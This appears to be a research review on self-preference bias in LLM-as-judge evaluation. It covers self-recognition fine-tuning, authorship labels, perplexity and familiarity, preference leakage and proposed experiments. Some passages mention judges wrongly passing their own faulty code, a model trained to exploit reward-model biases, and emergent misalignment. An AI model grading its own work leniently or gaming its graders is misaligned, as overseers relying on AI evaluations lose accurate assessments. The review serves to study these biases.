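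The size of the effect also depends heavily on the control. Self-recognition training on CNN/DailyMail raised GPT-3.5's preference for its own summaries on that dataset from 0.431 to 0.970, a judge shift of 0.54. The specific effect is 0.34 when measured against the readability-trained model and 0.80 against the vowel-trained model.

### Agreement on single pairs

These results compare whole models. Whether a model prefers a particular summary because it recognises it is a separate question, which Panickssery and colleagues do not claim to have settled. They do measure how closely recognition and preference agree across test pairs, using Kendall's $\tau$. For any two test pairs, the statistic considers whether the one with the higher recognition confidence also has the higher preference confidence. $\tau$ is the share of cases in which it does, minus the share in which it does not. For GPT-3.5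 on XSum before training, $\tau$ was 0.41, so the two confidences gave the same order in about 70% of cases, ignoring ties.

In Panickssery and colleagues' figures, this correlation changes considerably for GPT-3.5 as recognition improves, although they write that it does not change meaningfully. Training on 500 XSum articles raised $\tau$ from 0.41 to 0.74 on XSum and from 0.37 to 0.82 on CNN/DailyMail. Training on CNN/DailyMail raised it to 0.65 on XSum and 0.42 on CNN/DailyMail. Their statement fits Llama 2 somewhat better. After training on XSum, its $\tau$ stayed at about 0.5 on CNN/DailyMail but fell from 0.73 to 0.58 on XSum.

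A rise in $\tau$ is compatible with the causal hypothesis, because a model that recognises its text more reliably would also favour it more reliably. The timing fits less well, since recognition should improve first if it drives preference. Fine-tuning on just two XSum examples raised GPT-3.5's $\tau$ on CNN/DailyMail from 0.37 to 0.64, while its recognition there fell from 0.481 to 0.453. Its answers to the two questions thus became more closely correlated before its recognition improved. More confident answers after fine-tuning might explain part of the rise, but the pattern is what one would expect from a model that has begun to treat the two questions as one.

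### Telling the judge who wrote what

Panickssery and colleagues also ran a test without fine-tuning, which avoids all of these problems. They added the name of the source in brackets after each summary, sometimes correctly and sometimes with the two names swapped. On XSum, GPT-4's preference for its own summaries was 0.73 with correct labels and 0.32 with swapped ones, so after the swap it favoured the other source's summaries, which carried its name. GPT-3.5's preference fell from 0.61 to 0.46. On CNN/DailyMail, GPT-4's preference fell only from 0.94 to 0.89. Llama 2's preference did not change with the labels on either dataset.

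If items carry real model names, a judge might favour those labelled "GPT-4" because text about GPT-4 tends to be flattering. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* avoids this by labelling items only as "your own selection" or as the work of "another language model". Ten models judged sets of twenty story elements that a model had chosen from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, so the sets contained no model's prose. For each judge, the study matched 40 of the judge's own sets with 40 sets by others that the judge had rated about equally without labels, then showed every set under both labels.

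The "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale compared with the "other" label. The true source made a difference of 0.02 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Claude Opus 4.7 produced the label gap by raising its scores for sets labelled as its own, while GPT-5.5 produced it by lowering its scores for sets labelled as someone else's. In a second test on research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 points out of ten but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12.

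Information about authorship in the prompt can therefore change a judge's verdict. It is less clear whether a judge identifies the author without being told and acts on that. A simple classifier identified the model behind a set of story elements 51% of the time, against 10% by chance, so the sets contained clues to their author. Without labels, the judges showed no self-preference after the study's corrections, so they either could not detect these clues or did not use them.

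### Claiming the better text

Direct evidence supports the possibility that a model picks the better text and calls it its own. In *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024) based their test on security questions, such as a bank's question about your first teacher. Ten models wrote questions whose answers were meant to help them identify themselves, and all ten then answered the questions without knowing their purpose. Each model then had to find its own answer among two, three or five candidates.

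Over more than 45,000 verdicts per model, Davidson and colleagues found no consistent self-recognition. The models' choices instead followed a ranking, with weaker models claiming the answers of stronger ones. Claude 3 Opus chose its own answer over GPT-3.5's in about 88% of pairs, which looks like excellent recognition, but GPT-3.5 chose its own over Claude 3 Opus's in only about 30%, far worse than guessing. The pattern stayed much the same when the models were asked which answer they preferred.

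St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, call this the quality heuristic. Because of it, recognition scores partly measure preference, so some correlation between recognition and preference is built in. It also raises the recognition scores of strong models, whose own text is usually better.

St. Amand and colleagues estimated the size of the heuristic with 20 models, using each model's rating on Arena, a public leaderboard based on people's votes between pairs of answers. Within a given judge and subject, the gap in rating between the judge and the other writer accounted for 23% to 34% of the variation in recognition accuracy. When the judge compared two texts, recognition accounted for 61% to 89% of the variation in preference, depending on the subject. Some recognition seems to remain after correcting for ratings. For comparisons against an equally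 rated model, the fitted accuracy was above chance in 21 of 23 judge configurations and averaged 0.60. Part of that remaining accuracy may still come from differences in quality, because an Arena rating is a rough guide to the quality of any one answer.

Judges can still favour their own output when a task has an objectively correct answer. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had judges decide whether pieces of code would pass particular tests, which can be checked by running the code. They divided the rate at which a judge wrongly passed its own failures by the rate at which it wrongly passed the failures of unrelated models. For nine open-weight judges, this ratio was 1.88 when they recognised their own output and 0.72 when they did not. On a set of instruction-following tasks, the ratios were close, at 1.16 and 1.09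 respectively, with overlapping confidence intervals.

Both the recognition hypothesis and the quality heuristic predict the figures for code. Under the quality heuristic, a judge that finds faulty code correct will both pass it and claim to have written it. Pombal and colleagues did not train any model to recognise more or less of its own code, so their split cannot distinguish the two explanations. Familiarity could also be a common cause of recognition and preference, since a model's own text tends to be predictable to it. However, *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) found that the fine-tuning which turns a raw model into an assistant barely shifts its preferences as a judge toward predictable writing.

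### Recognition training in newer models

St. Amand and colleagues also repeated the training experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3.0 30B. They trained LoRA adapters of rank 32 on the correct answers to recognition questions. Each subject had 100 examples, balanced between the model's own text and text by another model, with 80 used for training and 20 for validation. Each run went through the training examples 20 times in batches of 16, at a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$, and so made only about 100 small updates.

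The question came in four formats. The model saw either one text or two, which were either quoted in the user's message or presented as if they were the model's own earlier replies. All four formats used ordinary chatbot requests from a collection called ShareGPT. Three more runs, also with two quoted texts, used article summaries, sensitive questions and programming tasks instead.

None of the training runs included questions about quality, but when St. Amand and colleagues asked the trained models which of two responses was of higher quality, the rate at which they chose their own rose by a median of 0.25. When the models saw one response at a time and had to say whether it met their standards, the median rise was 0.07. The average rise on the two-response question was 0.47 for Qwen, 0.31 for Llama and only 0.05 for GPT-OSS.

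These questions still closely resemble the training task, and a model that has merged the two questions into one would show the same rise. The AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark is a more demanding test. It contains 805 varied instructions, and the judge has to rank all the models' responses to each one, so a habit of answering with the digit of its own text doesn't help. St. Amand and colleagues tracked the average rank that each judge gave to its own base model's responses, so the tuned judge was again grading fixed texts.

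After training on pairs of quoted ShareGPT responses, GPT-OSS ranked its own text 0.76 places higher and Qwen ranked its own 0.45 places higher. Training on single quoted responses produced smaller gains of 0.14 for GPT-OSS and 0.37 for Qwen. The other formats and subjects produced weaker and less consistent shifts. Llama ranked its own text lower after training in five of seven runs.

St. Amand and colleagues suggest that the Llama result may be noise, or that the smallest model could not generalize from a two-way choice to a ranking. If it is noise, the small gain of 0.14 elsewhere could be noise too. The model that changed most also differs between the two measures. GPT-OSS barely changed on the two-response question but gained the most places on AlpacaEval, while Llama changed a lot on the question but lost places on AlpacaEval. A single underlying rise in self-preference should have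 shown up more evenly across the two measures.

The study had no control training on an unrelated task, so part of the shift might have occurred with any small fine-tuning run. For example, *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that recognition training can reverse emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behaviour that sometimes follows fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, but that the other kinds of fine-tuning tested worked about as well.

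St. Amand and colleagues also did not measure whether the rankings became less accurate. A judge that ranks its own text higher than before may be correcting an earlier tendency to underrate it. Showing that the higher ranks were undeserved would require a measure that corrects for text quality, like the one in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*

### Claiming another model's text

In the study's most informative runs, GPT-OSS 20B learned to answer recognition questions as if Qwen 3.0 30B's responses were its own. These runs used the same question, format and amount of training as the earlier ones, and changed only which answer counted as correct.

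Training GPT-OSS to claim Qwen's text as its own is a better test than an ordinary control task, which differs from recognition training in many ways at once. Training on vowel counts, for example, changes the question, the relevant features of the text and the difficulty. With a false identity, the rival explanations predict different results. If light fine-tuning tends to make any judge favour its own text, GPT-OSS should favour GPT-OSS's text, and there is no reason to expect Qwen's to gain. If the training only makes the judge better at detecting differences in style, the judge should not favour either model in particular. Qwen's text should gain only if the judge's preference follows the text it has learned to claim.

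Qwen's text moved up by 1.14 places, more than GPT-OSS's own text had gained after training with correct labels. St. Amand and colleagues also did the reverse, training Qwen to claim the text of GPT-OSS 120B. They used this larger version because Qwen could too easily tell the smaller version's text from its own. The text of GPT-OSS 120B rose by 0.33 places.

This is the best evidence so far that recognition training changes a judge in a specific direction. It makes general side effects of fine-tuning an unlikely explanation, at least for the larger of the two shifts. But the evidence comes from only two models, and the second effect is less than a third of the first. The ranks also cover only the claimed model's text, so it is unclear from them whether GPT-OSS ranked its own responses lower or raised Qwen's at the expense of third parties.

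GPT-OSS did not write Qwen's text, so it cannot have ranked that text higher because it truly recognised its own work. In this respect, the result fits the original hypothesis poorly. GPT-OSS may now mistake Qwen's text for its own and favour it for that reason. A simpler explanation is that it learned to treat Qwen's text as the correct answer, and now favours that text in other tasks because of whatever features it learned to look for.

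A researcher could separate these accounts by repeating the training with the same pairs and correct answers but neutral wording, asking which text came from "source B". If the preference for Qwen's text rose just as much, the claim of authorship would have no effect, and rewarding a judge for picking out any one writer would make it prefer that writer. If the preference rose less, the difference would be due to the word "you". Neither St. Amand and colleagues nor Panickssery and colleagues report such a run.

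### Disguising the author

Another way to test the hypothesis is to leave the judge unchanged and alter the text so that the judge can no longer recognise it as its own. Panickssery and colleagues suggested this as a next step because it applies to individual texts and requires no fine-tuning. Mahbub and Feng (2025) carried it out in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*.

Mahbub and Feng used multiple-choice questions about long passages from the QuALITY dataset. Five models each chose an option and gave a short reason, then judged their own answer against those of the other models. Mahbub and Feng kept only pairs in which exactly one answer was correct, and only verdicts that stayed the same when the two answers swapped places. They focused on what they call harmful cases, where the judge's own answer is the wrong one. In these cases, recognising an answer was correlated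 with preferring it ($r = 0.63$).

Another model disguised the judge's answer by replacing only two words with synonyms. The judges then recognized their own answers less often and chose the competitor's correct answer more often. In a follow-up with four more judges, accuracy on harmful cases rose from 27% to 34% for Mistral-Small-24B and by about three points for each of the other three.

A clumsy synonym might have made the judge's answer worse, which would also have lost it votes. To check this, Mahbub and Feng showed the same edited pairs to judges that had written neither answer, and those judges changed their verdicts much less. They also paid 30 people to compare 500 answers with their edited versions, with five people comparing each pair, and found no detectable difference in quality.

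These checks are good evidence that the wording of a judge's own answer affects that judge in a way it does not affect other judges. They do not show that recognition causes the effect, and the follow-up figures give reason to doubt that it does. Mistral-Small-24B identified its own answer as its own only 8% of the time, yet it preferred its own wrong answer in 73% of harmful cases. The synonyms lowered its recognition by about one point but raised its accuracy by almost seven.

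A stronger disguise had the opposite effect. When Mahbub and Feng asked the judge to paraphrase the competitor's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own style, recognition and self-preference both increased. They had been expected to collapse without a difference in style. Mahbub and Feng conclude that the judge relied on content instead and chose the answer it agreed with.

A commenter on Panickssery and colleagues' forum post summarising their study had described this mechanism in general terms. To grade an answer, a judge in effect answers the question again and compares the two answers. Two runs of one model are more likely to agree than runs of two different models, so the judge favours its own answer without recognising it. If asked who wrote that answer, the judge is also likely to identify it as its own, because the answer it agrees with looks better. This may explain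 part of the correlation of 0.63.

Strong judges, at least, favor their own style of reasoning as well as answers they agree with. Mahbub and Feng attached the judge's own style of reasoning to the competitor's correct option, and the competitor's reasoning to the judge's wrong option. The three stronger judges then chose the correct option more often, so they gave some weight to their own style of reasoning even when it supported an option they had rejected. The two weaker judges chose their original wrong option more often.

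The last test used short programs. Mahbub and Feng had a separate model rewrite the judge's faulty solution in a different coding style, and they kept only versions whose output matched the original on every test case. For both judges, accuracy on harmful cases rose or held steady against all six competitors. But a fall in self-recognition does not explain every gain. Against solutions by GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy rose from 23% to 55%, while its recognition of its own code stayed at about 14%. The sample is small, as the percentages are consistent with about 22 problems. Still, Llama-3.3-70B seldom recognised its own code even before the rewrite, so the new coding style probably helped it in some other way.

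## Training writing style and testing the judge's taste

Style can affect a judge's verdict even when the judge cannot tell who wrote the text. Training a model to write in a particular style might therefore change its taste as a judge, without any training on authorship. Under this hypothesis, a model fine-tuned on cheerful answers in short paragraphs would then give such answers higher scores, whoever wrote them.

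The usual explanation is familiarity: a judge may favour text that it finds predictable. Researchers measure predictability with the surprise score. For a text $y$ with $T$ tokens, written in response to a prompt $x$, it is

$$S_\pi(y \mid x) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

A lower score means a more predictable text. With natural logarithms, a text whose every token had a probability of 0.25 would score 1.39 nats per token. Many papers instead report perplexity, which is $e^{S}$ (4 in this example) and ranks texts in the same order.

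Supervised fine-tuning works by lowering this score on its training examples, so training on cheerful answers makes cheerful answers more predictable to the model almost by definition. It is much less obvious that the model, when acting as judge, gives higher marks to predictable text. Training could affect the marks in two ways. The judge's taste for predictable text may stay constant while training changes which texts are predictable to it, or that taste may grow, so that the judge rewards conventional writing of every kind more than before.

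### Predictability and high marks

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that judges tend to favour text they can predict. They used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, in which people had compared answers from two models. They computed the perplexity of both answers under each of six open models, grouped the pairs by the difference, and compared how often the model and the human raters picked a given answer in each group. Four of the models favoured the more predictable answer more strongly than people did. For those four, it made little difference whether the judge had written one of the answers. They concluded that self-preference is essentially a preference for familiar text, since a model's own text tends to be especially predictable to it.

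The comparison with people is sensible because predictable answers may simply be better, in which case people would favour them too. But the study could not compute perplexities for GPT-4, which showed the strongest self-preference. GPT-4 agreed with the human raters 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer and only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other one. OpenAssistant's Pythia-12B, one of the four models that clearly favoured predictable text, underrated its own answers by the same measure, whereas familiarity alone would have made it overrate them.

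Later results also suggest that familiarity only partly explains judges' preferences. Pombal and colleagues sorted the outputs in their study by perplexity and examined the quarter most predictable to each judge. Within that quarter, judges still wrongly passed their own failures on code 1.48 times as often as those of unrelated models, but only 1.03 times as often on medical conversations. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) compared answers in different languages and found a correlation of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between a judge's preference and the difference in log-perplexity, so that difference accounts for 9% to 16% of the variation in preference. At the same difference in perplexity, the judge was still more likely to choose an English answer if the other answer was in Chinese.

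Research on reward models, which are language models retrained to output a score instead of text, gives better support for a connection between writing and judging. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models built on Llama and on Gemma differ systematically in the values they reward. These differences persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models on the same data, and the study traced them to the probabilities that the underlying models assign to text. *One Bias After Another* (2026) warns that a reward model may give a generator inflated scores by favouring the style of the base model they share.

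### Two model families followed through training

All these studies compare fully trained judges. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Arman Nik Khah and Arvin Bahreini instead measured models' writing and judging at each stage of training.

They used two families of open models with about 7 billion weights, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. The developers of both released a copy after each stage of post-training, which turns a raw model into an assistant. OLMo-2 has four versions: the base model, then one each after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), DPO, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Zephyr has three: the base model (Mistral-7B), then one each after SFT and DPO. Each of the seven models wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts, one of which asked for a story about the last phone call ever made. Eleven of the 1,400 attempts were empty, leaving 1,389 stories.

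The first few tokens of a text are hard to predict without context, which makes short texts look more surprising than long ones. One OLMo-2 story, which consisted only of the word "Silence", scored 6.2 nats per token. Nik Khah and Bahreini therefore put the writing prompt in front of each story and averaged surprise over the story's own tokens.

As judges, the models read two stories followed by an unfinished sentence about which response was more creative, or in a second version, which was better. The verdict was the probability of "A" or "B" as the next token, averaged over both orders. This works even with base models, which do not reliably follow instructions. Each judge compared 200 pairs, 20 per prompt, all from the other family. Nik Khah and Bahreini then fitted the equation

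$$p_x = a + b\,(S_x - S_y) + c\,(\log L_x - \log L_y),$$

where $p_x$ is the probability that the judge picks story $x$ over story $y$, $S$ is a story's surprise score under the base model of the family that wrote it, and $L$ is its length. The slope $b$ measures the judge's taste for predictability at equal length, and a negative value means that the judge favours the more predictable story. If learning to write predictably also taught a model to reward predictable writing, $b$ would become more negative as training went on.

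A model that cannot judge stories still produces probabilities, but a slope fitted to them would be meaningless. Each judge therefore had to pass a competence check by preferring an intact story to the same words in random order in at least 80% of 60 pairs. When asked which story was better, all seven judges passed, choosing the intact story in 88% to 100% of pairs. The table shows the change in each model's writing and its slope as a judge when asked that question.

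| Model | Surprise of its stories to the other family's base model | Slope $b$ as a judge | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 base | 1.915 nats per token | −0.057 | −0.12 to −0.01 |
| OLMo-2 SFT | 9.2% lower | −0.048 | −0.11 to +0.01 |
| OLMo-2 DPO | 7.0% lower | −0.064 | −0.16 to +0.03 |
| OLMo-2 final | 7.7% lower | −0.069 | −0.18 to +0.03 |
| Zephyr base | 2.105 nats per token | +0.024 | −0.01 to +0.06 |
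| Zephyr SFT | 24.9% lower | +0.023 | −0.02 to +0.08 |
| Zephyr DPO | 24.0% lower | +0.076 | −0.03 to +0.20 |

Post-training clearly made the writing more predictable, and nearly all of the change came with supervised fine-tuning. The judges' taste for predictable writing barely changed. The stories in an average pair judged by OLMo-2 differed in predictability by 0.40 nats per token. At that difference, the base judge leaned towards the more predictable story by about 2.3 percentage points and the final judge by about 2.8. Zephyr's DPO judge leaned slightly towards the less predictable story.

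The intervals are wide enough that some drift could have gone undetected, so Nik Khah and Bahreini estimated how much. They resampled the ten prompts 5,000 times, refitted both the base and the trained judges on each sample, and took a one-sided 95% upper bound on the growth in preference for the more predictable story. The largest bound was 2.7 points on an average pair and about 5 points on the pairs with the widest gaps in surprise. These bounds are small compared with the 25 points by which recognition training typically raised models' preference for their own text in the study by St. Amand and colleagues, but drift within them could still have doubled the original leaning.

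### Length, position and the word "creative"

Other habits of the judges did change, so the method can detect a change in judging. When the judges were asked which story was better, the length coefficient $c$ rose from +0.071 to +0.175 over Zephyr's training and fell from −0.069 to −0.158 over OLMo-2's. If the logarithm is natural, doubling a story's length raised its chance of winning by about 5 points with Zephyr's base judge and 12 points with its DPO judge, and lowered it by about 11 points with OLMo-2's final judge. OLMo-2's coefficient may have fallen because its trained judges marked down unfinished stories. The stories were limited to 220 tokens, and some of the longest stop mid-sentence.

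When asked which story was more creative, the judges of both families increasingly favoured longer stories. The length coefficient rose from +0.005 to +0.108 for OLMo-2 and from +0.121 to +0.202 for Zephyr. Position bias also grew, as the average gap between a judge's verdicts in the two story orders rose from 0.15 to 0.37 for OLMo-2 and from 0.15 to 0.21 for Zephyr.

Training also made the judges unreliable when asked which story was more "creative". The two base models preferred the intact story to its scrambled copy 95% and 88% of the time, but OLMo-2's three trained judges did so only 47% or 48% of the time. They mostly answered "A" regardless of which story came first. Zephyr's SFT judge chose the scrambled text in 87% of pairs, with 99% of its probability on the two answer letters. Using the SFT models' chat format made little difference, but replacing "creative" with "better" restored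 sensible answers. The "better" question originally said "more better", but both SFT judges also passed with the correct wording.

Nik Khah and Bahreini think that Zephyr's SFT judge treats unusual text as creative, whether or not it makes sense. A simple preference for familiar text doesn't easily explain its choices. Scrambled words are far more surprising than any normal story, so a judge that only rewarded low surprise would have chosen the intact story nearly every time.

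### How much weight the null result can bear

The study's intervals are based on only ten independent cases, because stories written for the same prompt resemble each other. Resampling so few cases can understate the uncertainty, and Nik Khah and Bahreini acknowledge that their bound may be optimistic for this reason.

Each pair also compares stories from two different training stages. Training made the writing more predictable, so the more predictable story usually comes from the later stage. When Nik Khah and Bahreini added the difference in stage to the equation, using only stories of at least 400 characters, the "better" slope of OLMo-2's final judge went from slightly negative to +0.011. They therefore report only that they did not detect the predicted drift, and make no claim about the direction of any judge's taste.

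The judges showed no drift towards predictable writing. Later-stage stories are more predictable but probably also more polished, so a judge that only got better at recognising polish would have seemed to drift too. The test could still have missed a growing taste for predictability if the judges had also come to dislike something else about later-stage stories.

Another limitation is that the surprise scores in the equation come from base models, not from the trained judge. This is suitable for testing whether judges come to reward conventional writing in general, but it only indirectly tests whether a judge favours whatever has become familiar to it. The indirect test still provides some evidence, because post-training makes largely the same stories more familiar to both families. For each story, Nik Khah and Bahreini subtracted the surprise score under a family's base model from the score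 under its fully trained model. The differences for the two families correlated at 0.68 on OLMo-2's stories and 0.80 on Zephyr's. The other family's later stories should therefore also have been more familiar to a trained judge, which should have favoured them if it rewarded familiarity.

Probably the most serious gap is that no judge read stories by its own family, so the test missed the familiarity each family has only with its own style. Between the least and most familiar stages, OLMo-2's trained model gained 1.015 nats per token of familiarity with OLMo-2's stories, and Zephyr's gained 0.569 with Zephyr's. Subtracting what the other family's model also gained leaves 0.692 for OLMo-2 and 0.261 for Zephyr. The judging test therefore did not examine roughly two thirds of the new familiarity in OLMo-2 and nearly half in Zephyr.

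Chen, Wang and colleagues had models judge their own output before and after post-training, and found less self-preference afterwards. Llama-3.1-8B had a DBG score of 25.6% as a base model and 0.2% after Meta's post-training. The hypothesis predicts the opposite, but each version judged its own answers, so the texts changed along with the judge. The base model also needed two worked examples in its prompt to give verdicts at all, so the fall may have more to do with learning to judge than with style.

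The training may also have covered both roles. Nik Khah and Bahreini describe it as the models' ordinary post-training and do not report whether the data included requests to compare or grade texts. If it did, the models practiced judging directly, which might have suppressed a preference for predictable writing or produced some of the length and position biases. Such a broad training mixture is also a weak test of any one style, since it changes the model's knowledge, instruction-following and tone together.

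Finally, both families are small, and a planned third, Tülu-3, dropped out of the study. Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, followed Tülu-3 through its training for a different purpose. They asked models to rate the persuasiveness of one-sentence claims on a seven-point scale. With one version of the prompt, a denial of misinformation outscored the misinformation by 2.44 points after supervised fine-tuning and by 3.29 after DPO, although neither sentence offered evidence. Documents about an invented person also changed the ratings of claims about him. Post-training can thus considerably shift a small model's verdicts on the content of a text, which makes it less likely that taste failed to drift because training generally has little effect on judging.

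### Trying to vary predictability alone

A cleaner test needs pairs of stories that come from the same model at the same stage of training, are equal in length and quality, and differ only in how predictable they are. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried three ways of making such pairs with Zephyr's final model.

They first asked the model for responses to which it would assign a probability below 10%. Only 11 of the 29 resulting stories were more surprising than the stories they were paired with, and the 29 were slightly less surprising on average. The model tended to produce melodrama about apocalypses and hidden rooms, which may be predictable to a language model.

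Next they raised the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.3, which makes improbable tokens more likely. Surprise rose by 0.768 nats per token, but some stories stopped making sense. In one, a river appears on a map, in the next line it has not existed for centuries, and then it is missing from the map.

The third approach kept the sampling unchanged and paired stories that happened to differ in predictability. Selecting pairs for a wide gap inflates the measured gap, so the researchers chose pairs using half of each story's tokens and measured the gap on the other half. It was 0.176 nats per token, about a quarter of the gap from the higher temperature.

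Before running any judges, the two authors rated a sample of stories without knowing which were the less predictable ones. They had decided in advance that every less predictable story must score at least 3 out of 5 for coherence, with a median of at least 4. The higher-temperature pairs and the selected pairs both failed this test. Across the eight pairs the authors read, three of the less predictable stories scored 2 or lower, compared with one of the more predictable stories, and the authors preferred the more predictable story in six pairs. They did not run any judges on these pairs.

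This also affects how to read the earlier evidence, because a judge that marks down surprising text may be correctly marking down broken text. Wataoka and colleagues partly control for this by comparing judges with people, but a judge could also detect faults that casual human raters miss.

### Preference leakage

Li and colleagues appear at first to have found the effect that was missing in OLMo-2 and Zephyr. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, then fine-tuned small "student" models on each set of answers. The students started from base models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, so that they would not already have another assistant's style. The three large models then judged the students against each other, and they often favoured the student trained on their own answers. Li and colleagues call this preference leakage.

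Their score compares two judges, $i$ and $j$, each with its own student. If $W_{ij}$ is the win rate that judge $j$ gives to the student of model $i$, the score is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{W_{ii} - A_i}{A_i} + \frac{W_{jj} - A_j}{A_j}\right], \qquad A_i = \frac{W_{ii} + W_{ij}}{2},$$

with $A_j$ defined in the same way. Suppose that each judge gives its own student 60% of the wins and the other student 40%. Then each $A$ is 50%, and the score is 20%. The table shows the averages over two collections of test questions, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

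| Pair of judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

All the large scores involve Gemini. This may be because GPT-4o and Llama write so similarly that their students are hard to tell apart, or because Gemini is the only judge with a strong bias. The score can't be used to distinguish these explanations, because one biased judge is enough to raise it. For example, if two students are equally good, but judge $i$ gives its own student 70% of the wins and judge $j$ splits them evenly, the score is 21% even though only $i$ is biased.

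Training students on a judge's own answers had a much larger effect than training them on its preferences. Li and colleagues measured a score of 23.6% after supervised fine-tuning on answers written by GPT-4o or Gemini, compared with 5.2% after DPO on pairs of answers that those judges had labelled. The copied features also carried over to a second student. A new Mistral student trained only on the first student's answers still produced a score of 19.3%, or 22.3% when the second round used different prompts.

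Recognition does not seem to be necessary. The judges identified their students' text with only 30% to 52% accuracy on pairs, which is about chance or worse. A small classifier trained for the task picked the right student out of three 82.4% of the time, so the text did contain identifying clues. Some of these clues were stylistic. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when another model neutralised the style of the answers, and to 9.8% when it neutralised the format. Li and colleagues call the effect of changing the wording minor, but for this pair it lowered the score to 11.2%. Some of the reduction may come from having one model rewrite both students' answers, which gives them a common author.

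None of this training changed the judges. GPT-4o graded every student with the same weights, so the preference leakage experiment compares how a fixed judge scores different texts, while the question here is how scores change when the judge changes. The experiment shows that a judge can give extra credit to text resembling its own. A further experiment would be needed to show that a judge trained into a new style gives that extra credit to text in the new style.

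Li and colleagues' definitions come close to this, since they count a judge as related to a data generator if the judge has learned from the generator's text. But in their inheritance experiments, the generator learned from the judge's text.

### Implanting a single habit

The most direct test would be to train a model to have one artificial habit, such as a stock phrase, layout or tone, and then ask it to judge texts with and without that habit. No published experiment appears to have done this.

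In the closest experiment, Chen, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama and a Qwen model on the same chat conversations. The two models had DBG scores of 2.1% and 1.1%, well below the 6.1% and 7.6% of the two companies' own assistant versions, which were trained on different data. If models come to favor the style they are trained on, two models trained on the same data should rate each other's answers about as highly as their own. But the two models' answers may also have become more alike, and training on a collection of conversations teaches many habits at once.

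A better experiment could start with several thousand ordinary answers and use a program to insert a harmless phrase, such as "in short", before the last sentence of each. One copy of the model trains on these altered answers, a second on the same answers with "all told" instead, and a third on the original answers. The training sets are otherwise identical, so any difference between the first two copies must come from the phrase.

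Before testing the judges, the researchers would have to confirm that training had produced the habit. They could use the procedure from *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), which studies models with deliberately implanted quirks. A separate language model scores how often a quirk appears in responses to 435 prompts that should bring it out and 1,000 general prompts that should not. In the directly trained models, the quirk appeared in at most 1.0% of responses to the general prompts. If the habit were a stock phrase, a text search would be enough to count it.

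Each copy would then compare two versions of each frozen answer, one with each phrase, in both orders. In an invented example, the original model picks the "in short" version 50% of the time, the copy trained on "in short" picks it 58% of the time, and the copy trained on "all told" picks it 47% of the time. The 11-point difference between these two copies would measure the effect of the phrase. Comparing both with the copy trained on unaltered answers would show whether the phrases gained or lost favour.

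The same data could test whether familiarity is the cause. The researchers would compute the surprise score of every frozen text under each copy. If familiarity drives the verdicts, the preference should change most in the pairs where training most changed the difference in surprise. A phrase suits this test because it has little effect on the rest of the answer, which avoids the damage to quality that ruined the less predictable stories. But it barely changes the average surprise of a long answer, so the answers should be short.

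A fourth copy could separate the effect of reading the phrase from the effect of writing it. It would be trained to predict the same "in short" answers, placed as documents in the user's message, but would write its own replies without the phrase. If its judgements shifted as much as those of the copy that learned to use the phrase, familiarity would be enough to explain the effect. If only the copy that used the phrase came to favour it, the cause would have to involve the model's own way of answering.

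A first trial could use existing models with implanted habits. Anthropic used LoRA to train one to exploit a list of biases in reward models, and had a judge model check its responses for ten of them, including five held out for testing. Asking the trained model to grade fixed answers with and without those features would take little compute. But the result would be harder to interpret than if the implanted habit were a meaningless phrase, because the training was about pleasing graders. A model that rewarded the same features might be applying what it had learned about grading, regardless of how its own writing had changed.

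## Training preferences or harmful conduct and testing the judge's scores

Fine-tuning can change a model's preferences and how it treats people, as well as how it writes. A model might learn to name the sloth as its favourite animal, or to give dangerous medical advice. If such a disposition affects the model in every role, it should also change the scores the model gives as a judge, perhaps even for texts that never mention sloths or medicine.

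Three different measurements can look like evidence of a judge shift. For example, a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice may assign a higher probability than before to a harmful answer that another model wrote (a raised likelihood). It may rate the answer's harm as two on a scale from one to five, where the original model gave it a four (a lenient verdict). When asked about itself, it may say that it is a harmful system (an admission). Only a change in the verdict is a judge shift, and none of the three results implies the others.

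### Judges with a favourite animal

In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) gave models a preference for one animal and had them score texts that don't mention animals. They used two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B.

Some of the judges got their liking for an animal from a system prompt, a standing instruction at the start of the model's input. One such prompt told the model that it loves elephants and thinks about them constantly. For the other judges, Kim and Choi fine-tuned the model with two passes over 400 preference items about a single animal. The items appear to come from a pool combining 26 questions about preferences with 24 answer templates that name the animal. This is generator training, because the model learns to state a preference and never practises comparing or grading anything.

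The judges scored frozen texts that the original model had written. Some were lists of invented words, others were lists of numbers such as 4.27, and a filter rejected lists that named the animals. The score of a list $x$, written in response to a prompt $q$, is its log-likelihood under the judge $J$:

$$r_J(x) = \log p_J(x \mid q).$$

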